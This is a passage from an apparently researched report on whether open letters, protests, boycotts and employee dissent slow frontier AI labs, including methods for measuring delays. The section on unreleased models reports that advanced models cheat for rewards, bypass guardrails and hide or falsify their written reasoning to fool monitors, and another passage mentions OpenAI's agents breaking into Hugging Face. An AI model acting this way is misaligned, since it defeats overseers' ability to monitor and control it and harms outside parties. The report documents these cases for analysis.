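The public index has too few observations. To date the 2024 acceleration, Epoch AI fitted a similar model to 17 records from four years. Two lines fitted better than one in most resamplings, but the 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. A method that can place a near-doubling in the rate of progress only within a 17-month window will not find a delay of a few weeks. Monthly scores from inside a lab would help a great deal. A researcher should also repeat the analysis for dates on which nothing happened, to see whether noise alone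 produces apparent effects.

**Comparing labs.** Researchers can subtract the change at a lightly pressured lab from the change at a heavily pressured one to remove influences common to both, such as a worldwide chip shortage. They need a measure of pressure for each lab and reason to think that the labs would otherwise have moved in parallel. The method fails badly for 2023. OpenAI gained 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, while Meta, which started much further behind, gained about ten over roughly the same period. Subtracting would wrongly attribute a loss of more than a year's progress at OpenAI to the letter.

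Comparisons between labs can also mislead because rivals react to each other. Suppose a protest delays lab A by six weeks, and lab B hires some of A's frustrated researchers and finishes two weeks early. Comparing A with B gives an effect of eight weeks, although A lost only six. If B instead copies A's pause, the comparison gives zero, although both labs are late. Log-perplexity scores cannot yet be compared between labs, but Mowshowitz suggests that how scores change within one family of models matters most at first, which would at least let researchers compare each lab with its own history.

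**Adding up dated delays.** Instead of using scores, the researcher lists every training run with its planned and actual dates, assigns causes to the difference, and uses each lab's lead to convert the result into a frontier delay. Overlapping delays should be counted only once. If a lab stops for security work in weeks 1 to 4 and honours a staff request to stop in weeks 3 to 6, it has lost six weeks, and only the last two depended on the request alone. The estimate also depends on the original plan being realistic, and a company that benefits from appearing cautious has a reason to announce an ambitious date and then postpone it.

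A prospectus is one possible source for the missing plans. A company is legally liable if its prospectus misleads investors, so a statement that a training run started a month late deserves some weight. Risk factors deserve much less. Anthropic's filing has over 90 pages of them, and a warning that backlash could harm the business isn't evidence that backlash has changed anything. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear costs for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will host outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the industry does. That is useful evidence of how the company expects to respond to pressure aimed at it alone.

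Court discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, can produce messages that their authors never expected outsiders to read. But it covers only what the suit is about. A copyright case may bring out emails about datasets but none about when a training run was due to start. Judges also often keep commercially sensitive material sealed.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access to its systems and staff, could see the schedules directly. METR's visit to Anthropic, a separate and earlier arrangement, shows how much such access can add. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development.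 Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could share with others.

In a structured expert estimate, researchers ask each expert privately for a best guess and a range, once for what happened and once for what would have happened without the pressure. They then combine the answers, giving more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers. But experts have been poor judges of the underlying pace. Mowshowitz recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate came out well above that. The staff polls at Anthropic were too high, if read as estimates of the company's pace. Experts who misjudge the pace by that much cannot reliably say where a lab would have been without a six-week delay.

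Before an event such as a court ruling or a planned protest, forecasters can publicly register the date and score they expect for the next record if the event happens and if it doesn't. Nobody can then adjust the baseline to suit the result. However, labs and forecasters may both expect the event and respond early, which shrinks the measured effect. Conditional forecasts can also include the confounding described above, since a forecaster may predict faster progress "if there is a large protest" because large protests follow fast progress. Resignations and incidents come without notice, so forecasters would need to update a standing forecast every month to have a baseline for them.

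### A measurement protocol

A workable protocol would follow training runs, because their dates are accurate to the day and index scores are not. Before approving a run, a lab gives an embedded evaluator a file listing the planned start and finish dates, the chips reserved, the team size and the expected score. The evaluator keeps the file confidential but publishes its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who moves a date by more than a week or cancels a run writes down the reasons within seven days.

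| Record | Who holds it | Result that counts for an effect | Result that counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned and actual dates of every run, including cancelled ones | Embedded evaluator | The date moves after the pressure starts, by more than runs usually slip | The date had already moved, or the slip is typical |
| Memo explaining each change | Lab, with a copy to the evaluator | Managers turned down an earlier date that they could have met, and name the pressure as a reason | Late chips, a failed test or security work would have taken as long |
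| Use of the freed chips and staff | Evaluator, from the lab's scheduling logs | They stay idle or move to safety work | They go to other capability work, and the next model is as strong on the planned date |
| Dated log of protests, letters, departures and incidents | A university or nonprofit | Pressure rose with no incident nearby | An incident in the same weeks explains both |
| Dates of rivals' runs | Each lab's evaluator, pooled | Rivals keep to their schedules or slow down | Rivals speed up by as much as the lab slows |

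Suppose a run starts nine weeks late after a staff protest. Runs at that lab usually slip by four weeks, and according to the memo, a security upgrade caused two more weeks of delay. That leaves three weeks that the protest may have caused. The lab makes up one of them by improving its existing model, so its net delay is two weeks. The frontier is also delayed by two weeks if the lab's lead is at least that long and its rivals keep to their schedules.

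A single run cannot show whether pressure caused a delay, because delays vary from run to run even without pressure. If these ordinary delays have a standard deviation of four weeks, researchers would need about seven pressured runs and seven unpressured ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-week effect. For a three-week effect, they would need about 28 of each. Labs start few large pretraining runs a year, so the evaluators would have to pool data across companies, and for small effects the memos would be better evidence than the averages.

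Labs could mislead evaluators by padding their planned dates or writing flattering memos. Evaluators can check the plans against chip reservations and purchase orders, which cost money to fake. They could publish the delays, without naming the lab or run, a year after each run ends, when the dates have lost most of their commercial value. If the pressured runs started as punctually as the others, researchers could rule out a typical training delay of six weeks or more, but not one of a week or two.

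## Open letters, protests and public opinion

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking labs to pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the signatories wanted the six-month pause to start immediately, to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the main developers. If the labs did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. In the text reproduced in Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023), the signatories argued that AI able to compete with humans poses profound risks, that the top labs admit this, and that nobody was planning for it with enough care.

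According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause requested in its open letter did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. The limit on new systems was unclear. The letter refers to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, but the FAQs refer to "larger" models, and a lab with better methods could train a more powerful model without making it larger. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so its rivals could not have known where a size limit lay. The signatories also did not propose a way to verify a pause.

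The signatories listed in The Decoder include Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Three DeepMind researchers also signed, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not.

No frontier lab announced a pause in the six months after the letter. In May 2023 Google said it was training Gemini, its next flagship model, which it unveiled in December as a rival to GPT-4. Anthropic and Meta released Claude 2 and Llama 2 in July, but both were weaker than GPT-4, so the letter's request did not apply to them. That month seven American companies also made voluntary promises to the White House on testing and security, none of which limited training. Other factors explain the plateau in the best public scores after GPT-4 better than the letter does.

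The signatories who ran AI companies also kept building models. Stability AI released its first language models in April, though they were far less capable than GPT-4. Musk had incorporated xAI in early March, before the letter appeared. He announced the company in July and released its first model, Grok, in November. A six-month pause on models beyond GPT-4 would not have held xAI back, because it had no model yet, and would have given it time to catch up. However, none of the thirteen models that set records on the Epoch index between September 2024 and June 2026 came from xAI, although the company has competed with other labs for chips and researchers.

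Governments did not impose a moratorium. On the day the Inquirer covered the letter, the British government published a plan for AI in which it promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation". European lawmakers were already negotiating what became the EU's AI Act. The letter's clearest effect was to bring the idea of a pause into mainstream debate.

### Marches, hunger strikes and boycotts

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, this time calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. Bengio signed again, joined by his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The ban would apply to systems that did not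 yet exist, so labs could continue every planned training run without openly defying it.

Some protesters made demands of particular labs. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company pause work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) until safeguards and regulation were in place. The strike lasted 30 days, and the press reported no dialogue with the company. In the same month Michaël Trazzi, who later founded the campaign group Stop the AI Race, joined a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London.

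Trazzi's group has had one apparent success. Its main demand at DeepMind was that the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, agree to pause if the other labs did, and Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to this, according to the event page of Stop The AI Race. The timing is consistent with the protest having influenced him. But being open to a pause is not a commitment, and Hassabis may have held that view before anyone protested.

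On 21 March 2026 the group marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco. Dozens of people gathered outside Anthropic, where the march began (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). Total attendance was nearly 200 according to *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Dada, 2026), and the organisers' page lists 189 attendees. None of the companies responded publicly.

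The marchers wanted each chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly did the same. The writer Robin Sloan joined a second march in July because he admired how exact this demand was. He writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. A conditional promise answers the labs' main excuse, since no lab would have to stop while its rivals continue.

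But the promise doesn't require a lab to change any plans until the last rival signs. The condition is also hard to meet. If six labs each had an 80% chance of keeping the promise, and decided independently, the chance of all six keeping it would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Labs would not decide independently, and the campaign relies on this. Each public commitment might make the next one easier, although one defection would release everyone else.

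The marches did not grow much during 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, more than 300 people marched in London in February and hundreds in November. Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) reports that about two dozen people attended the September rally at Dreamforce, a software conference. On 14 November about 150 people gathered at OpenAI's headquarters, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, fewer than had marched in March. The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities. Between March and November, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the kind of alarming event that campaigners expect to draw people to protests.

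Over eight months, the campaign shifted its demands from chief executives to governments, while turnout changed less. On 20 October activists held a nationwide walkout, and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that they wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and better rules from Congress. In November the San Francisco protesters asked for a treaty between the United States and China to prohibit superintelligence, days before the two countries' presidents were due to meet. One protester, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, applied the labs' argument about competition to countries, saying that if only the United States slows down, China takes the lead.

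Boycotts aim to reduce the labs' revenue. Dada reports that QuitGPT, a group that took part in the March protest, claims millions of public commitments to reduce or stop the use of AI tools. That is the group's own count, and it measures pledges rather than cancelled subscriptions. If a million people cancelled a $20 monthly plan, the company would lose about $240 million a year in revenue. The effect on capability work would depend mainly on whether investors took the cancellations as a sign of further losses.

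### Outcomes of 43 disputes over AI

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* examines 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or govern AI. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and added cases from two earlier studies and from the news. From 87 candidates, they dropped those without a concrete demand on an identifiable target, and they stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new patterns. One researcher coded all the cases and two others each checked half. The coder and checkers disagreed on 12 cases, mainly because the checker had found further evidence, and settled these by discussion.

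The researchers sort outcomes into four levels. At the individual level, someone gets a remedy, such as compensation or a corrected exam grade. At the system level, an organisation repairs the AI system or withdraws it. At the structural level, a law, policy or way of operating changes. The fourth level covers disputes that are unresolved or produced at most a symbolic response. One dispute can have outcomes at several levels.

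By a count of the cases in the researchers' table, 21 of the 43 disputes led to the repair or withdrawal of a system, 15 led to a structural change, and 30 had at least one of these results. Six produced a symbolic response or nothing, and the other seven were still going on without a result. The researchers picked well-documented cases for their variety, so 30 out of 43 is not a success rate.

Only two of the disputes, the 2023 pause letter and Reichstadter's hunger strike, were aimed at slowing frontier AI development, and both are among the six that achieved nothing or a symbolic response. The successful campaigners usually asked for much less. Public bodies made seven of the sixteen withdrawals, including that of a British algorithm for grading school exams. A hospital and a charity made one each, and companies made the other seven, but several of the companies gave up something marginal.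 Apple, for instance, dropped a photo-scanning feature it had not yet launched.

Four disputes ended within the year they began. In each, people could see the harm and trace it to a particular decision, and the organisation had an easy alternative. The British government, for example, went back to teachers' grades within days. The pause letter lacked these advantages. Its signatories warned of harm that had not happened yet, and their demand threatened the commercial direction of a whole industry. The researchers conclude that one factor cannot replace another, so a large coalition cannot make up for the lack of a body able to enforce the demand. If they are right, larger marches on the labs would achieve little, and the campaigners' turn towards governments makes sense.

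### Polls and voters

Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. Such figures depend heavily on the question. When the Pew Research Center asked in June 2025 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned, 50% said more concerned and 10% more excited. Someone tired of chatbots and someone who fears extinction would both choose "more concerned", and the question did not cover training runs.

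Survey results on AI risk vary even more. In a 2017 survey, half of Americans called AI the greatest existential threat to humanity, but in other surveys that asked about many dangers, AI ranked only slightly above asteroids. Support for a pause looks steadier. In April 2023, soon after the open letter, YouGov found that more than half of Americans backed a pause on some kinds of AI development, and the result held across several wordings.

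It is unclear whether people would vote based on this issue. In one 2023 survey, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue. But equally few named Medicare or Social Security, and politicians who cut those programs risk losing votes, so this question is a poor guide to what voters will punish. Asking what people would pay or give up to slow AI would be more useful.

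Protest turnout gives a rough idea of how few concerned people act. If two thirds of the San Francisco Bay Area's roughly six million adults think AI is moving too fast, the March protest drew about one in 20,000 of them. The Bay Area also has unusually many people whose jobs depend on AI. However, marching takes far more effort than voting, and small movements have sometimes influenced governments when a party feared losing seats.

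Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how public pressure can restrict a technology. After the Fukushima meltdown in 2011, large protests broke out and Chancellor Angela Merkel faced a threat from the Green party in state elections. She announced a moratorium and a review, which led to the phase-out. The Greens had campaigned against nuclear power for decades, whereas supporters of an AI pause had no comparable party in power anywhere in 2023.

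### Earlier technologies as a guide

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* that technologies with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity and the printing press, always spread in the end. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, thinks that this is the wrong comparison. Individual inventors developed most of those technologies, whereas a few very large companies are developing frontier AI amid rivalry between states. He adds that "in the end" can mean a long time, since Japan's rulers kept most foreign technology out for almost 300 years. He therefore looked for technologies with similar commercial or strategic backing that societies had nevertheless restrained, and asked how much protest had contributed. He defines its influence as

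influence = P(outcome with protests) − P(outcome without protests)

If protests raised a project's chance of cancellation from 20% to 60%, their influence would be 40 percentage points. The table gives his estimates and adds who made each decision.

| Outcome | Influence of protest (points) | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| UK emissions cuts, 2019 | 40–70 | Government |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 | University advisers |
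| Europe's halt on new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 | Governments |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 | Government |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a geoengineering experiment | 10–30 | Project scientists |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 | Government |
| First national bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 | Governments |
| Later nuclear arms treaties | 5–15 | Governments |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons | 5–15 | Government |
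| Sweden drops its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 | Government |
| Stricter CFC treaty, 1990 | 1–10 | Governments |

The two geoengineering estimates differ because one of the projects had a problem besides public opposition. Both projects were steps towards cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The Harvard-led SCoPEx team planned a test in Sweden that would release no particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, published a letter demanding its cancellation. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee put the test on hold, and the team has not planned another. The British SPICE project also faced an open letter, from a group that eventually won the support of more than 50 organisations. But several SPICE engineers had applied for a patent on a related balloon, and the lead scientist gave that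 conflict of interest as the reason for cancelling.

Harrison's estimates are one person's judgement, based on only two to four hours of work per case. He says that he may have missed important history and that he has taken part in AI protests himself. He looked for restrained technologies in which protest might have mattered and set aside others, such as a cancelled American supersonic airliner, where cost or technical trouble seemed more important. He also included no movements that failed. His figures are therefore evidence of how much protest helped where a technology was restrained, but not of how often protest succeeds.

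Another limit is that governments or people running a research project made the decision in every case in the table. No company in the table gave up its main product while its rivals kept theirs, which is what the 2023 letter would have required of a lab that stopped alone. Harrison accepts that universities are probably more sensitive to public pressure than companies with billions invested. He suggests that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when he says universities dominated the research.

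DuPont, a leading producer of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, came to support a treaty in the 1980s once it expected to profit from selling substitutes. The United States also stood to gain even if it acted alone, with benefits of about $3.5 trillion against costs of $21 billion. Harrison sees no substitute that would lead AI labs to accept a phase-out. Rodriguez points out that customers could keep using existing models during a pause on training. This makes a pause easier for the public to support but does not give the labs a reason to accept it.

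Harrison studied genetically modified (GM) crops in much more depth, spending 70 to 80 hours on their history and surveying six historians. In the 1980s most Europeans had barely heard of the technology. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Press coverage had turned hostile after the mad cow crisis and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, although neither involved GM crops. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients, several countries banned particular crops, and by 1999 the European Union had in effect stopped approving new ones. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

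Some features of this case carry over to AI. The GM industry was rich and lobbied hard, no GM disaster had occurred, and a few small but eye-catching protests attracted a lot of coverage. The coalition against GM crops included farmers, consumer groups and religious organisations. The October 2026 walkout had a similar range of backers. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the nurses' union National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement.

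Other features of Europe's GM food case do not apply to AI. Green parties sat in several European governments, and individual countries could block approvals for the whole EU. Shoppers gained little from GM food and could easily buy something else, so supermarkets had good reason to drop it. AI labs give much of their product away and spend heavily in the hope of later profits, so a boycott puts less pressure on them. Harrison concluded in 2023 that protests could make people more worried about AI but that a pause was unlikely in the short run, mainly because campaigners lacked political allies.

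The GM campaign also had only regional success, keeping the crops out of most European fields while their development continued elsewhere. By 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on less than 0.1 million hectares, while American farmers grew them on more than 70 million. A similar success against AI in Europe would change which AI products Europeans can buy but barely affect frontier development. Success in the United States would matter far more because most frontier labs are there.

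These estimates allow a rough calculation for AI. Suppose that protests raise the chance of a six-month pause binding every frontier lab by five percentage points. The average delay would be 0.05 × 6 months, or about nine days. If protests raised the chance by 20 points, the median of the midpoints in Harrison's table, the average delay would be about five weeks. The 20-point figure is probably too high, since his cases leave out the failures. In practice there would be either a full six-month pause or none, and so far there has been none.

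### Whether warnings advertise AI

Some critics think safety campaigners have made things worse, because warning that a technology might end civilisation also makes it sound like a good investment. Within days of the 2023 letter, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors objected that its talk of powerful digital minds was hype. If the critics are right, some of the pressure described above has sped up capability work.

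The best evidence that warnings about AI can speed up its development comes from the years before ChatGPT. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about AI for more than twenty years, and the San Francisco protesters in November carried signs bearing the title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by interesting many people in the idea, helping DeepMind find early funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know what influenced OpenAI's founding.

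Warnings can also have the unintended effect of making governments want to speed up AI development. A politician who believes that extremely powerful AI is close may worry most about China getting there first. As British prime minister, Rishi Sunak took the risk of extinction seriously and also wanted to dramatically speed up the development of his country's AI capability.

There is less evidence that warnings have attracted investors since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter, and by then anyone could judge the technology by using it. Anthropic's share price jumped on the day it announced a training delay, which would fit the idea that warnings act as advertising, but this is weak evidence because the company had other good news that day.

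Warnings about extinction also increase opposition to AI development. In one experiment, people who had read or watched coverage of extinction risk became more likely to support a pause. Campaigners use frightening statements to recruit. The web page for the October walkout quotes someone who puts the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%. The fall in support for GM crops suggests that the tone of coverage matters more than the amount, and coverage saying that a product might kill its users may not help sales.

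Both sets of evidence can be right because they concern different periods. When few investors took AGI seriously, a warning about it was also news that someone thought it possible. Once hundreds of millions of people had used a chatbot, another open letter could add little to the publicity AI already had. The early speedup may still be larger than the later delay. If Yudkowsky's warnings helped OpenAI start even a few months sooner, and that head start has lasted to the present, they advanced the frontier by more than the nine days or five weeks by which protest might be expected to delay it.

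## Staff dissent inside the labs

A lab's employees could slow its work without their managers' consent because they do that work, whereas protesters can only ask the lab to stop. But employees' clearest victories have been on issues other than slowing development, and the largest kept a frontier lab on its existing course.

### How employees could slow a training run

When employees refuse to work on a model, managers can usually give the work to someone else, so a refusal delays a training run only when few people have the necessary skill. Thirty objectors in large teams might cause no delay. But suppose four engineers know how to restart a large training run after chips fail, three of them refuse to work on the next model, and the lab needs five weeks to train substitutes. The run begins three weeks late if they refuse two weeks before the planned start, but on time if they refuse two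 months before.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, argued in August 2026 that nobody could rationally do capabilities research at a frontier lab at that time, because each person or lab that stops makes it easier for others to stop. The argument depends on colleagues also stopping. If they don't, the lab replaces the objector, perhaps with someone less careful. Mowshowitz, who quoted Irving's comment in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, did not agree with him but said he was much less confident about this than he had been two weeks earlier.

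A safety team has a formal veto if the lab's rules require its approval before training or release. A veto is stronger than a petition because the work can't proceed until the team agrees. But managers write the rules, appoint the team and can overrule it. A senior scientist whom the company badly needs may have more power to block a project than the team does.

Leaks give journalists and lawmakers information that only staff have. Leaks slow a lab only if someone with power over it acts on the information, and they can backfire if managers respond by letting fewer people see safety results.

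Losing the goodwill of staff also hurts a lab, since unhappy researchers work less hard and recruits listen to them. Amodei's account of recruits who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices suggests that rivals notice such preferences. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise these practices because Anthropic hires partly for cultural fit. If so, rivals would overestimate how much recruits care about them.

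Many employees also own shares in their company. An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if she helped persuade her company to pause and the pause cut the shares' value by 10%.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017, used image recognition to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied software and engineering help. Its employees learned of the contract in early 2018, and about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. According to press accounts of the meeting, she gave the backlash as a reason, saying it had been terrible for the company. Executives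 rarely attribute such decisions to objections.

Google gave up little by leaving Maven. The contract was worth about $9 million, according to press reports, less than 0.01% of its parent company's $137 billion revenue that year. Leaked emails suggested that the work might grow to $250 million a year, still under 0.2% of that revenue. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Google's capability work also continued, and in October 2018 its researchers published BERT, a language model that beat earlier systems on many standard tests.

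A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to build AI for weapons. He said the company would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. When employees held sit-ins over the Israeli contract in 2024, Google fired about 50 people.

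In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge its employees had won in 2018. Company leaders wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. That July, the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* cites evidence, mostly from outside academic journals, that large AI companies now do more military work and meet less resistance from their staff.

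### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board controlled the company on behalf of a nonprofit, and its formal duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. That weekend it chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Two months earlier Shear had said that he favoured slowing AI development from what he called a speed of ten to one or two.

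By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. About 740 of some 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

This is the strongest display of staff power at any frontier lab, and the staff used it to restore the previous leadership. It ended Shear's tenure as chief executive. He had publicly favoured a much slower pace, although nobody knows whether he would have slowed OpenAI. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, interprets the crisis as a sign of tension over the push for faster progress. That interpretation needs caution, because Shear said at the time that the board had not acted over any specific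 disagreement about safety.

The staff had several reasons to sign. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had barely explained its decision. The crisis also threatened an upcoming sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Microsoft made OpenAI employees' threat to leave credible by offering jobs to everyone who left. It already had rights to OpenAI's technology and the chips to continue the work. If the staff had gone, the move might have delayed their work by weeks or months, so their success may have left the frontier further ahead than it would otherwise have been.

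Employees who want slower development have less leverage when they threaten to quit than OpenAI's staff had in 2023, because those who join a rival lab continue their capability work there. They could leave frontier research altogether, but they would give up far more than OpenAI's staff risked.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, warned that automated AI research could make capability grow faster than people can understand or control it. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask any lab to pause or slow down at that time. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a request for an option that governments and companies could use later.

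The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch and 1,386 later. These totals combine all the companies, so they give only an upper limit on the share of staff who signed at each one. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in early 2026, so even if every signatory had worked there, fewer than a third of the staff would have signed, compared with 96% in 2023. The same calculation gives at most about 2% at Meta and under 1% at Google, though only a small part of either company works on frontier models. Anthropic is far smaller, so its share could be much larger.

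Of the first twenty people listed on *Pacing the Frontier*, eight are at Anthropic, four at OpenAI or its foundation, four at Google and three at Meta. The other is John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines. The list opens with executives and well-known researchers, so these counts do not show how ordinary employees were divided.

Several signatories run the companies they work for, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and four other Anthropic co-founders. Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both formally endorsed the letter. The letter is therefore poor evidence that staff forced managers to do anything. The companies gave up little by endorsing it, since it contained no requests of them, and its point about competitive pressure gave managers a reason not to slow down alone.

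Publishing the names could still matter, because a manager who knows that her counterparts at rival labs have signed takes less risk in proposing a joint slowdown. Schulman wrote that he signed to help make it widely known that labs may need to coordinate, and that he would like them to start designing ways to do so before the government gets involved.

The signatories disagree about how serious the risk is and what "pace" means. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%. Dean Ball, a policy writer who also signed, said that most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. For example, if automation would otherwise make progress ten times as fast as now and an agreement held it to three times, these signatories would have their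 slowdown, but the public indices would still show the frontier speeding up.

### The dispute over unreleased models

By November some employees were making stronger demands in private. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Axios published on 24 November. She reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

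The sources gave technical reasons for their worry. In reinforcement learning, a more capable model can get better at earning rewards by cheating, including by bypassing safety guardrails. Researchers have relied on reading the steps a model writes out before it answers, but the sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version that satisfies the people monitoring them.

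People at both companies have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would delay their release indefinitely, but capability work could continue at full speed. Ending new training runs would affect that work directly. Mills does not say how many employees support either proposal.

OpenAI told Axios that its models may come out more slowly because of safety rules it has recently introduced. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company may slow down or hold back even at a cost to itself, and that it had delayed pretraining to improve security. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios account includes no response from executives to that charge, though Anthropic's remark about slowing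 down at a cost to itself comes close.

Anonymity lets employees speak without risking their jobs, and more than two dozen sources are unlikely to share one personal grudge. But readers cannot tell what jobs the sources hold, or whether they ran the tests they describe or only heard about them. Some of the people who described the debates work outside the two companies. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. If the two labs together had 8,000 employees and 1% wanted training to stop, those 80 people would still outnumber Mills's sources by about three to one. Her report is good evidence that the dispute exists but weak evidence of how many employees are on each side.

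A lab may also hold back a model for ordinary reasons. In August Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its staff were meanwhile using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data.

The report reached lawmakers quickly. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserve to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the next year. Both wanted Congress to act, which is slower than employees refusing to work but could bind every American lab.

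Employees who speak openly may be punished for it. In October OpenAI fired members of its safety team who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company alleged a breach of trust, while the researchers said the firings would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Even if OpenAI's allegation is correct, colleagues who cannot see the evidence may still conclude that raising concerns is risky.

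### Research on ethics teams and bargaining power

Frimpong asks why ethics and safety teams lose influence at companies that publicly support them. He defines ethics suppression as a condition in which a company's formal ethical oversight has little practical effect on its decisions. This can happen even if the company is not hostile to ethics. Shorter schedules leave reviewers less time, several departments share responsibility so none can stop a project, and a team may be able to give advice but not to take a concern to someone who can act on it.

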